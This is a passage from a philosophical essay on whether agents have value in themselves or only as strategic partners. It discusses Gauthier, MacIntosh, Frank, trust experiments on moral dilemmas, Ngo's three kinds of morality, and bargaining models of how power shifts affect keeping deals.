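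MacIntosh proposes that the agent change what it wants. Before the harvest, the neighbour cares only about his own corn. He will get more of it if he becomes someone who wants to keep his word to people like the first farmer. Once he has changed, he returns the help because he wants to. He also has no reason to change back, since he now judges his options by his new preferences. This makes the change more stable than Gauthier's disposition, which would leave his original preferences in place, so he would still be tempted to cheat.

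MacIntosh argues that a person who does what she wants can still be acting morally, because whether she is selfish depends on what she wants. MacIntosh's agents come to care about doing the right thing for its own sake, whereas Hobbes's subjects behave well only because they fear punishment.

It is harder than it looks to say which preferences they should adopt. The obvious choice is to rank mutual cooperation first, ahead of exploiting the other person. MacIntosh shows that this may not be enough if the two choose in secret. Suppose mutual cooperation is now worth 40, exploiting the other 30, mutual defection 20 and being the victim 10. If each party thinks the other is as likely to cooperate as not, cooperating is worth

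0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25,

and defecting is worth

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25.

Two people who would both love to cooperate could still fail to do so.

MacIntosh therefore proposes preferences that depend on what the other person is like. His agent wants to cooperate with those who have matching preferences and are unlikely to defect. But it most prefers to defect against everyone else, including anyone who would cooperate unconditionally. A saint who helps people however they treat her will cooperate without an inducement, so the agent gains nothing by being good to her.

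This result counts against the hope that strategy will lead people to value one another for their own sake. Gauthier's definition seems to protect the saint, because she is certain to cooperate. But his argument for adopting the disposition gives no reason to protect her, unless mistreating her would deter other partners. MacIntosh recommends preferences that amount to a sincere commitment to deal fairly with those who deal fairly. These preferences don't involve valuing the other person for her own sake, because then they would cover the saint too.

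### Emotions as commitments

People can't usually change their preferences whenever it would benefit them, but in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can have a similar effect. Suppose two people want to open a restaurant together, and each could cheat the other without being caught. Neither would take the risk with someone who only calculates their own advantage. But a person who would feel terrible about cheating a friend has less to gain from it. With Gauthier's payoffs, cheating a cooperative partner brings an extra 1/3, so honesty is the better choice for anyone whose guilt would outweigh that gain.

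Guilt has this effect only if a person can't switch it off when it is inconvenient. It helps to attract partners only if those partners can detect it. Frank thought people can, at least sometimes, because blushes and many facial expressions are hard to fake. In an experiment he published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, strangers talked for up to half an hour before each played a single prisoner's dilemma in private. They also predicted one another's choices. More than half of the people whom others expected to defect did, compared with about a quarter of participants overall.

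Frank's theory predicts a mixture of honest people and cheats. Checking a partner's character takes effort, so when nearly everyone is honest, few people bother and cheats do well. When cheats become common, people check more carefully and honest people do better again.

Sympathy comes closer to valuing someone for their own sake than Gauthier's restraint does. A woman who likes her business partner wants things to go well for him, whether or not she is thinking about the restaurant's profits. Her affection is useful to the partnership because she doesn't feel it for the sake of that benefit. If she cared about him only while it benefited her, she would be a poor partner for the reasons that worried MacIntosh.

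### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested part of this idea with two economic games in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one experiment, participants could cooperate with or without first checking exactly what it would cost them. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants considered the cost. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had made the decision. Those who cooperated in this way were more trustworthy, and others perceived them as such.

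If people stop checking how much they would give up by cooperating because somebody is watching, their failure to calculate may itself be strategic. It could still be a reliable sign of trustworthiness if untrustworthy people find it harder to give or lose more by giving it.

The evidence has also weakened since then. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from each of 26 papers and succeeded for 14. One of the 26 was Jordan and colleagues' *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists that attempt as a failure. It had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original. Because the attempt tested only one result, its failure doesn't count equally against everything Jordan and colleagues reported.

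Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran larger experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of participants. They found that helping without checking the personal cost was a sign of trustworthiness, but this didn't hold for people who paid to punish someone else's selfishness. The evidence that observers placed more trust in people who helped this way was mixed. That matters for the strategic argument, because a trustworthy character brings no extra cooperation if potential partners don't respond to signs of it.

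Other experiments have studied trust in people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save several. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) used the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Participants learned that one person approved of pushing him because it is better to save five lives than one, while another rejected it because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences.

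Participants then played a trust game. They could send some of their money to the other player, the experimenters would multiply it, and the other player could return any amount. Sending more showed more trust. The table shows the average share of their money that participants sent, and how many preferred to play with the person who had refused the sacrifice. The trapdoor version of the story replaces the push with a switch that drops the stranger onto the track.

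| Version | Participants | Sent to the person who refused | Sent to the person who approved | Preferred the person who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 74% |
| Trapdoor, imaginary money | 101 | 67% | 56% | 65% |

In another study, with 292 participants, some of the people who approved of the sacrifice said they had found the decision very difficult. Participants judged them more moral than those who had found it easy, but didn't send them detectably more money. Struggling with the decision may suggest that a person cares about the victim.

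The experiments compare someone who respects each individual with someone who promotes the good of everyone. The person who approves of pushing the stranger may still value all six lives for their own sake and add them up. The results appear to favour the strategic argument, since people seem to want partners who won't treat others as tools, but they don't test whether people trust those who care about others more than those who only calculate their own advantage.

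In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks Crockett whether people like the refusal itself or the trustworthiness it suggests. Crockett answers that people can't see inside one another's heads, so they infer trustworthiness from judgements and decisions. If Crockett is right, the refusal earns trust only as long as people take it as evidence of how someone will behave.

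Participants may also just trust people who agree with them, since most of those in the footbridge and trapdoor studies opposed the sacrifice themselves. Everett and colleagues rejected this explanation because the minority who favoured the sacrifice did not consistently prefer partners who shared their view. Several studies by other researchers found the same overall distrust of people who approve of such sacrifices.

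Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, reached a different conclusion. They gave 930 people variations on a case in which a doctor can save several patients from a gas leak by diverting the gas towards a single soldier. Each participant could send up to 10 credits to a partner. Participants sent more to partners who agreed with them, by about 2.7 credits among those who favoured the sacrifice and about 1.5 among those who opposed it. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, people who opposed it received less trust overall.

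This study used one basic story, but Bostyn and colleagues saw the same preference for like-minded partners in a pilot that included the footbridge dilemma, and they note that later work by Everett's group found it too. The safest interpretation is that people trust those whose values resemble their own. If so, respecting others is most beneficial among people who already do the same, and a group that despises outsiders may place more trust in members who also despise them.

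### Those who need nobody's trust

A party that can get what it wants alone has little to gain from being trustworthy. Keep Gauthier's other payoffs, let half the population be constrained maximisers, and let u be what the party gets without cooperation. By the same method as before, constraint pays only if

p/q > 1/(2/3 − u).

When u is 1/3, the ratio must exceed 3, as in the original example. It must exceed 6 when u is 0.5, and 15 when u is 0.6. Once u reaches 2/3, the party does as well alone as it would with a partner, and no ratio is high enough. In the same way, the United States had less reason after 1815 to be a nation the Great Lakes peoples could trust.

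Mercy towards the powerless might still be useful if more valuable partners are watching. The stranger on the footbridge has nothing to offer anyone, yet participants' trust in a person depended partly on how that person would treat him. Kindness to someone like him may be better evidence of character than kindness to a rich customer, because it brings no obvious profit. But this protects the powerless only if the onlookers care how they fare or fear that they could be next. A planter's business partners may have done neither, and might have trusted him just as much after seeing him whip a slave.

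If a party really comes to value its partners for their own sake while it is weak and needs them, it should go on valuing them when it becomes strong. Partners who think ahead would prefer a party whose affection will last, but it is hard to tell in advance whether affection will last or fade once they are no longer needed. A party that expects to grow strong does better with affection that fades, as long as others can't tell the difference.

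### Passing for sincere

An agent gets the benefits of sincerity when others believe it is sincere, so it may do even better by faking sincerity. In the earlier case, half the population are constrained maximisers, p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. Suppose q is 0.2 because one exploiter in five can always pass for trustworthy and the rest never can. Exploiters still expect 0.40 on average, less than the 0.45 that a constrained maximiser expects. But those who can pass for trustworthy expect 0.67, and the others only 0.33. Gauthier's calculation therefore gives poor liars a reason to reform, but the best liars would lose by reforming.

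Frank answers that pretending to care all the time is difficult, and that the easiest way to look honest is usually to be honest. That may be true of a friend who sees someone every day. It is less convincing for a company that deals with the public through carefully written statements, or for a stranger who only has to pretend for ten minutes.

People can also give false impressions without trying. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) compared how trustworthy people seem in a trust game with how much they return. Those who refused to sacrifice one person to save others in the trapdoor case seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted the sacrifice, but they didn't return more. Someone could therefore attract trusting partners just by saying they oppose the sacrifice.

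### The wrong kind of reason

Even if sincerity pays, and no imitation would work as well, it wouldn't follow that other agents are valuable for their own sake. In *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss an evil demon who will punish people unless they admire him. They have an excellent reason to get themselves to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable.

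Philosophers call the demon's threat the wrong kind of reason, because it supports having an attitude only for the attitude's effects. The right kind of reason concerns a feature of the attitude's object, such as the courage of someone whom people admire. Similarly, a million dollars for believing that the Earth is flat would be a reason to try to believe it, but it wouldn't be evidence about the Earth. The distinction is especially important to philosophers who define a valuable thing as one that there is reason to value, because without it they would have to call the demon admirable.

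The neighbour seems to have the wrong kind of reason for valuing the first farmer. He wants help with his harvest, and he will get it if he comes to care about the farmer. He would gain as much by becoming attached to a cruel farmer who was just as strong and just as insistent on loyal partners. If the first farmer broke his back, the neighbour would gain nothing by valuing him, although the farmer would still have the same mind and many of the same plans. The benefit depends on the farmer's usefulness, so it can't show that his agency matters when he isn't useful.

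It is also hard to form an attitude just because it would be useful. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She will get the money before it is time to drink, and she doesn't have to drink to keep it. She wants to have the intention, but she can see that she will have no reason to drink, so she finds it hard to form. Someone who sees no reason to care about a partner except the benefits of caring is in much the same position.

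She can get around this slowly, by spending time with her partner, learning what he is trying to do with his life and helping him with some of it. She might then notice that he is funny, or that he has kept a failing farm going for years because his brother loved it. These are reasons of the right kind to value him, because they are about him. She had a strategic motive for getting to know him, but that motive didn't create the qualities she found. If agents do matter for their own sake, a selfish person could discover it this way, though if they don't, she may only have become fond of him.

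Gauthier could deny that there is anything to discover. In *The Incompleat Egoist* he assumes that value is always relative to whoever is choosing, and sets aside G. E. Moore's view that nothing can be good for one person only. If he is right, a person can be valuable only to someone. Once the neighbour has changed his preferences, the first farmer really is valuable to him, and it makes no sense to ask whether the farmer is valuable apart from that.

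This reply is consistent, but it limits what the argument can establish. The neighbour came to value the farmer because he needed the farmer's help. A conqueror who never needed anyone's help has no such reason to come to value others, and on this view he isn't overlooking anything when he gives the people he conquers no weight.

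## Does counting agency in both ways count it twice?

A neighbour who has grown fond of the first farmer still wants help with his own harvest. He now has two reasons to take the farmer's goals into account, because he values the farmer and also gains from working with him. Most people have both reasons to consider the goals of their friends and colleagues. If the two are really the same reason described differently, the neighbour will give the farmer's goals too much weight by adding them together.

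The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this worry in 2022 in *Moral strategies at different capability levels*. He distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards another agent. Care-morality means caring about its welfare, or how good its life is by the altruist's own standard. Cooperation-morality means caring about its agency, or its ability to achieve its goals as it defines them. Deference-morality means caring about obeying it. Ngo thinks each suits a different gap in ability, with care for infants and animals, cooperation for equals, and deference for trustworthy agents who are much more capable, such as a good leader. He adds that people easily overdo deference, and that cult leaders exploit it.

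Someone who cares only about her equals' welfare may still end up fighting them. They may disagree with her about what is good for them, they want things besides their own welfare, and they can't be sure of her motives. So even a selfish person often has reason to treat equals honestly and fairly. It is then unclear whether honesty and fairness belong among a person's values or among her strategies for getting what she values.

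Ngo gives arguments for and against valuing cooperation for its own sake. People care about honesty for its own sake, and he thinks this was the most robust way for cooperation to evolve. Love may have started as a way of strengthening relationships, but most people would still want love in the world if it stopped being useful. On the other hand, honesty is an odd goal, since hardly anyone wants to maximise the amount of it in the universe. Ngo also suspects that someone who values cooperation for its own sake and also pursues it for its benefits is counting it twice.

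His compromise is to value agents for their own sake and to cooperate with them as a means. He cares intrinsically about the welfare of everyone who exists or might exist, and about the agency of existing beings capable enough to have it, which excludes trees. He favours himself and those close to him, and he puts preserving agency ahead of increasing it. This avoids the objection about creating agents with easily satisfied goals. He then treats honesty, fairness and deference as ways of achieving what he cares about.

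### When the worry is right

We can count both an agent's value in itself and what we gain from its cooperation, just as a woman choosing a job can count both the pleasure of the work and the pay. She would be counting twice if she counted the pay and then added the value of everything she meant to buy with it, and it is easy to make the same mistake with agency.

Take the two parties who divide 100 units with fallbacks of 50 and 10, and who settle on 70 and 30. Suppose the stronger party comes to care about the weaker one, and adds a quarter of the weaker party's share to its own payoff. If it gets x, its payoff is x + 0.25(100 − x), and its fallback payoff becomes 50 + 0.25 × 10, or 52.5. The product of the gains is now

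(0.75x − 27.5) × (90 − x),

which is largest when x is about 63.3. The weaker party gets about 36.7 instead of 30. The stronger party has become a softer bargainer. It used to insist on at least 50 and would now settle for less than 40, because whatever it gives up goes to someone it cares about. Nothing enters this calculation twice. The fallbacks and the 100 units determine what cooperation is worth, and the 0.25 measures how much the stronger party cares.

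A stronger party that doesn't care about the weaker one at all could reach the same split by mistake. It notices that agreement will bring it 20 units more than fighting, decides that such a useful partner deserves some moral weight, and enters the same 0.25. But those 20 units are already its reason for offering the weaker party anything, so it gives away 6.7 units without gaining anything in return. If a party does care, with a weight of 0.25, and adds another 0.25 because cooperation is useful, it will agree to an equal split. By its original weight of 0.25, that is 10 units worse than a split of 63 and 37.

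To see what a weight rests on, remove the bargaining. Suppose the stronger party can divide all 100 units as it likes and the weaker party can do nothing about it. A weight based on expected gains should then disappear, because there are no gains to expect. A weight based on caring should remain, but it may not help much. If every unit is worth as much as the last, the stronger party keeps everything, because a unit is worth 1 to it in its own hands and only 0.25 in the other party's. If a share of x is worth √x, it maximises

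√x + 0.25√(100 − x),

and gives the weaker party about 6.

| Weight the stronger party gives the weaker one's share | Weaker party's share after bargaining | Without bargaining, if every unit is worth the same | Without bargaining, with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

With square-root returns, the weight would have to reach about 0.65 for the weaker party to get the 30 units it got from a completely selfish partner when it could still bargain. A powerful party can therefore value others' agency in itself and still treat them worse than a selfish party that needs them would.

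### Other ways to count something twice

Ngo's compromise avoids valuing cooperation twice, but it can still count agency twice. He defines welfare partly as good experiences and partly as having a lot of agency directed at human-like goals, and he also values agency separately. Suppose someone gives welfare a weight of 1, treats it as 70 per cent experience and 30 per cent agency, and gives agency a separate weight of 0.5. Agency then has a total weight of 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. She has overcounted agency if she meant 0.5 to be its full weight, but not if she intended 0.8. A commenter on Ngo's post complained that this definition of welfare blurs the distinction the post set out to draw between kinds of morality.

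Tomasik worries about a different case, in which people care about one another. If a woman cares about everybody, then helping a stranger seems good for both the stranger and her. In the bargaining example, an outsider who added up both parties' payoffs would count each unit the stronger party gets as 1 and each unit the weaker party gets as 1.25. If every unit were worth as much as the last, the outsider would give everything to the weaker party, just because the stronger party cared about it. Tomasik finds this kind of result weird, though he wonders whether it only seems so because most people direct much of their concern toward themselves. The outsider could ignore what people want for each other, but that would mean ignoring some of the things they care about most.

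### What the views advise

On a mixed view, an agent matters morally both because of the effects of its cooperation or hostility and because it is an agent. The table compares this view with the purely instrumental and purely intrinsic views in three cases where their recommendations differ.

| Case | Purely instrumental | Purely intrinsic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shifts after a deal | Keep the deal only if breaking it would cost more than it gains | Keep the deal, if valuing agency means respecting it | Keep the deal even when breaking it would cost somewhat less than it gains |
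| Nobody would see a breach | Go ahead | Refrain | Refrain unless the gain is large |
| A few strong people face many weak ones | Divide by power | Divide by number | Aim for a division by number, but expect power to affect the terms |

Suppose the parties have agreed on 70 and 30 units, and their fallbacks then change from 50 and 10 to 90 and 0. A new bargain between selfish parties would give the stronger one 95, so it could gain 25 units by abandoning the old terms. On the purely instrumental view, it should keep them only if it would lose more than 25 units by breaking its word, perhaps through lost trade with others. A mixed party also gives the weaker party's losses a weight of 0.25. The weaker party would lose 25 units, which adds 6.25 to the stronger party's reasons to keep the deal, so it should do so if its own loss from breaking it would exceed 18.75. If that loss would be 20,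 a purely instrumental party would break the deal and a mixed party would keep it. The mixed party can add the 20 and the 6.25 without counting anything twice, because the first is its own loss and the second reflects the weaker party's.

If the stronger party can break its word without penalty, giving the weaker party's share a weight of 0.25, or any weight below 1, won't be enough reason to keep the deal. Anyone who thinks the deal should stand anyway needs a reason besides modest concern for the other side's share. Ngo's preference for preserving agency over increasing it might supply one. If each unit the weaker party loses counts five times as much as a unit it fails to gain, the weight rises from 0.25 to 1.25 and the stronger party should keep its word.

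Another option is to treat respect for agency as a principle separate from concern about how well agents do. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other, one resembling a deontological principle and the other a consequentialist one. Someone who holds a view of this form can say that breaking the deal wrongs the weaker party, regardless of how well agents do in total. They also have to avoid counting the same thing under both principles. If breaking a promise is wrong only because it leaves someone less able to pursue her plans, then concern about how well she does already covers that wrong.

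Someone might also defend keeping the deal without appealing to either kind of principle. *A toy model of ethics which I've found helpful lately* objects to the idea that individuals should choose each action by its consequences, and compares it to asking every ten-second slice of a person to do the same. A person whose slices behaved like that would drop any plan as soon as it stopped being beneficial. Similarly, a society whose members reopened every deal when their power grew would struggle to finish long projects. This gives people a reason to keep deals within a society they want to hold together, but it gives a conqueror no reason to keep deals with people he doesn't want in that society.

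A shift in power can also change how the stronger side thinks about the weaker one. Ngo recommends cooperation between equals and care towards those who are much less capable, so a party that pulls far ahead may conclude that it should look after the others instead of negotiating with them. In 1831, US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Native nations were related to the United States much as a ward is to his guardian. A guardian who judges his ward's welfare by his own standard can do a great deal against her will and still believe he is doing right.

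Ngo's compromise partly guards against this, because he values the agency of anyone capable enough to have it, and the Great Lakes peoples did not become less capable when they became weaker. His replies to commenters are less reassuring. Asked why people shouldn't put more weight on animals' agency, he points out that animals eat poisonous things and run in front of cars. He adds that, to a more intelligent agent, a less intelligent one may not have well-defined preferences, because small changes in its situation can lead it to want very different things. A far more intelligent agent could say the same about humans. The commenter replied that keeping an animal off the road serves its own wish not to be run over. That seems a better justification, because it still depends on what the animal wants.

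### If nobody would know

Tomasik's cases of the private diary and the dying wish show the difference between the views more clearly. In the second case, a grandfather wanted his fortune to go to his favourite grandson. If the only person who heard him keeps quiet, the law will give her part of the money, which she plans to donate to charity. Tomasik mentions instrumental reasons to speak up, such as the risks of lying and the benefits of a culture that respects dying wishes. But a lie that nobody ever discovers will do little harm to that culture, so the purely instrumental view gives her no strong reason to speak up. The purely intrinsic view still does, because the grandfather wanted his grandson to get the money, not just to die believing that he would.

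A mixed view may forbid some secret harms and permit others. Suppose satisfying his curiosity by reading the diary is worth 1 to a guest, and his friend's wish that he not read it is worth 8 to her. With a weight of 0.25, her wish counts for 2, so he should leave the diary alone. But if he could gain 10 by secretly taking 10 from her, her loss would count for only 2.5 and he would take it. A weight below 1 protects people against secret harms in which they lose much more than the person responsible gains, but most people would also want a principle against secret theft.

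The purely instrumental view can provide some reason against secret breaches. If the guest's choice is evidence of what similar people do, then his reading the diary is evidence that others read his. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats cooperation between agents who can never affect each other as a bargaining problem, in which they must settle on a compromise without knowing one another's values or circumstances. On this approach, an agent can have a strategic reason not to betray people who will never find out, but only if those people cooperate on the same grounds, as in Oesterheld's argument.

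People are also rarely certain that nobody will find out. A breach that gains 10 but loses 200 if discovered is worth committing only when the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent, and someone who wants the 10 may talk himself into an estimate of 3 per cent. Ngo favours strong principles partly for this reason. Simple principles leave little room for picking considerations that lead to a convenient answer, and they depend less on beliefs about a particular case. One commenter answered that a manipulator could also have planted the principles. An instrumentalist who adopts a rule against breaking trust will behave much like someone who values agency for its own sake, at least until he becomes confident enough to make an exception.

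### Power and numbers

Suppose 10 people hold 80 per cent of the power in a valley, 90 people hold the rest, and the two groups want to use the land differently. If they divide 100 units of land in proportion to power, each of the 10 gets 8 units and each of the 90 gets about 0.22. If they divide it in proportion to the number of people in each group, everyone gets 1 unit.

An advantage of dividing by power is that bargaining settles the division, whereas dividing by number requires somebody to decide who counts as an individual and how to compare the strengths of their preferences. Tomasik sees the appeal of treating the bargaining outcome as the only one that isn't arbitrary. He resists doing so because animals and future generations would then get nothing unless powerful people happened to care about them.

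He points out that a veil of ignorance doesn't settle the matter, because whoever designs it must choose the probabilities. If the people of the valley imagine they are equally likely to be any inhabitant, each has a 90 per cent chance of being in the weak majority. If the chances are proportional to power, that falls to 20 per cent, and the veil mostly reproduces the inequality it was supposed to correct.

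Comparing preferences is no easier. According to the blog post *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy*, people at the Future of Humanity Institute looked for a single way to resolve negotiations or merge competing moral theories. Every way of weighting the parties had problems, and the one with the most good properties was a "very silly" one called min-max, which puts everyone on the same scale, from their worst possible outcome to their best.

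Tomasik gives an example of why such a scale is hard to accept morally. One agent's life can contain either 62 cookies or 63, so the last cookie moves that agent from 0 to 100. For someone else, 100 is a fulfilling life and 0 is many days of torture followed by death. If the two scales count equally, the cookie matters as much as preventing the torture. Tomasik would weight preferences by their intensity when deciding what matters in itself. For strategic purposes he would use each agent's own scale, since rescaling an agent's payoffs doesn't change how well it can bargain. The weight of 0.25 in the earlier example therefore depends on a unit being worth the same to both parties, which Nash's original calculation doesn't require.

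Someone with a mixed view can value all hundred people in the valley equally and still expect power to shape any agreement between them. If she belongs to the 10, she can give away more land than the others could have forced her to. If she belongs to the 90, she may accept 20 units while thinking her side deserves 90, because demanding 90 would probably start a fight that her side would lose.

Confusing the two kinds of weight can also spoil a negotiation. Suppose the animal welfarists and deep ecologists have equal power and are about to agree on an even compromise. The welfarists then ask for the animals to count as a party too, because being eaten alive matters far more to an animal than untouched wilderness does to a conservationist. If the animals together had 98 times the weight of either human side, the ecologists' weight would drop from a half to a hundredth. Tomasik expects the ecologists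 to object that this inflates the welfarists' influence. The objection would be right in a bargain, because the welfarists' goals already represent the animals and the animals can't help them win. In a moral calculation, the animals count in their own right, and adding the welfarists' concern for them would count them again.

### Is infringing someone's agency a kind of cheating?

A contributor to the forum LessWrong tries to combine the two views by treating any infringement of agency as a defection, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The contributor calls this agency ethics. On this account, an agent perceives its situation, has several possible actions, predicts and values their outcomes, and acts accordingly. Fraud interferes with its perception and predictions, coercion with its options, and advertising with its values. The contributor thinks other people should respond to a defection in kind,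 even if they only witnessed it, provided the victim plays by rules similar to theirs. Refusing to help is neutral. Creating value can make someone good, but it doesn't stop an infringement from being a defection.

In the trolley problem, the contributor would neither push the stranger off the footbridge nor divert the trolley, and would feel no guilt about the five deaths. The contributor also imagines a man who sits on a can of bear repellent, watching cat videos, while a bear mauls someone else. If the victim were a friend, the contributor would shove the man aside, but accepts that this is a defection and that the man could demand compensation.

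However, game theorists define defection by its payoffs, and many defections don't infringe anyone's agency. Suppose Hume's second farmer accepts help with his harvest, promises nothing, and then stays at home when it is his turn to help. He is a clear example of a defector, but he has neither deceived nor forced anyone, so he must count as neutral under agency ethics.

Coercion can also solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten households need a flood wall, and every unit a household pays towards it is worth 0.3 to each of the ten. A household that pays 1 gets back only 0.3 from its own payment, so none pays. If a council forces all ten to pay, each pays 1 and gets back 3. Someone who cares only about the benefits of cooperation should welcome the council. The contributor thinks most present taxes probably infringe agency, though a tax on land or natural resources could be acceptable.

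Agency ethics also condemns pushing the stranger off the footbridge when there are no witnesses, which the strategic argument does little to explain. One critic distinguished disliking violations of agency for their own sake from cooperating with any agent that can bargain. The contributor replied that nobody is bargaining, because the principle applies even to people who never meet. The critic answered that agents can bargain without meeting if they reason well enough about each other, and that such bargaining has nothing to do with respecting agency.

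The contributor says it would not be right to infringe one innocent person's agency to protect five others from the same treatment. That answer makes sense if agency calls for respect, but it is hard to defend if the aim is to minimize defections, since one is fewer than five. So agency ethics needs the view that agency matters for its own sake and calls for respect. Strategic reasoning can help witnesses decide how to treat someone who pushes strangers off bridges, but if there are no witnesses, only the stranger's own claim makes it wrong to push him.
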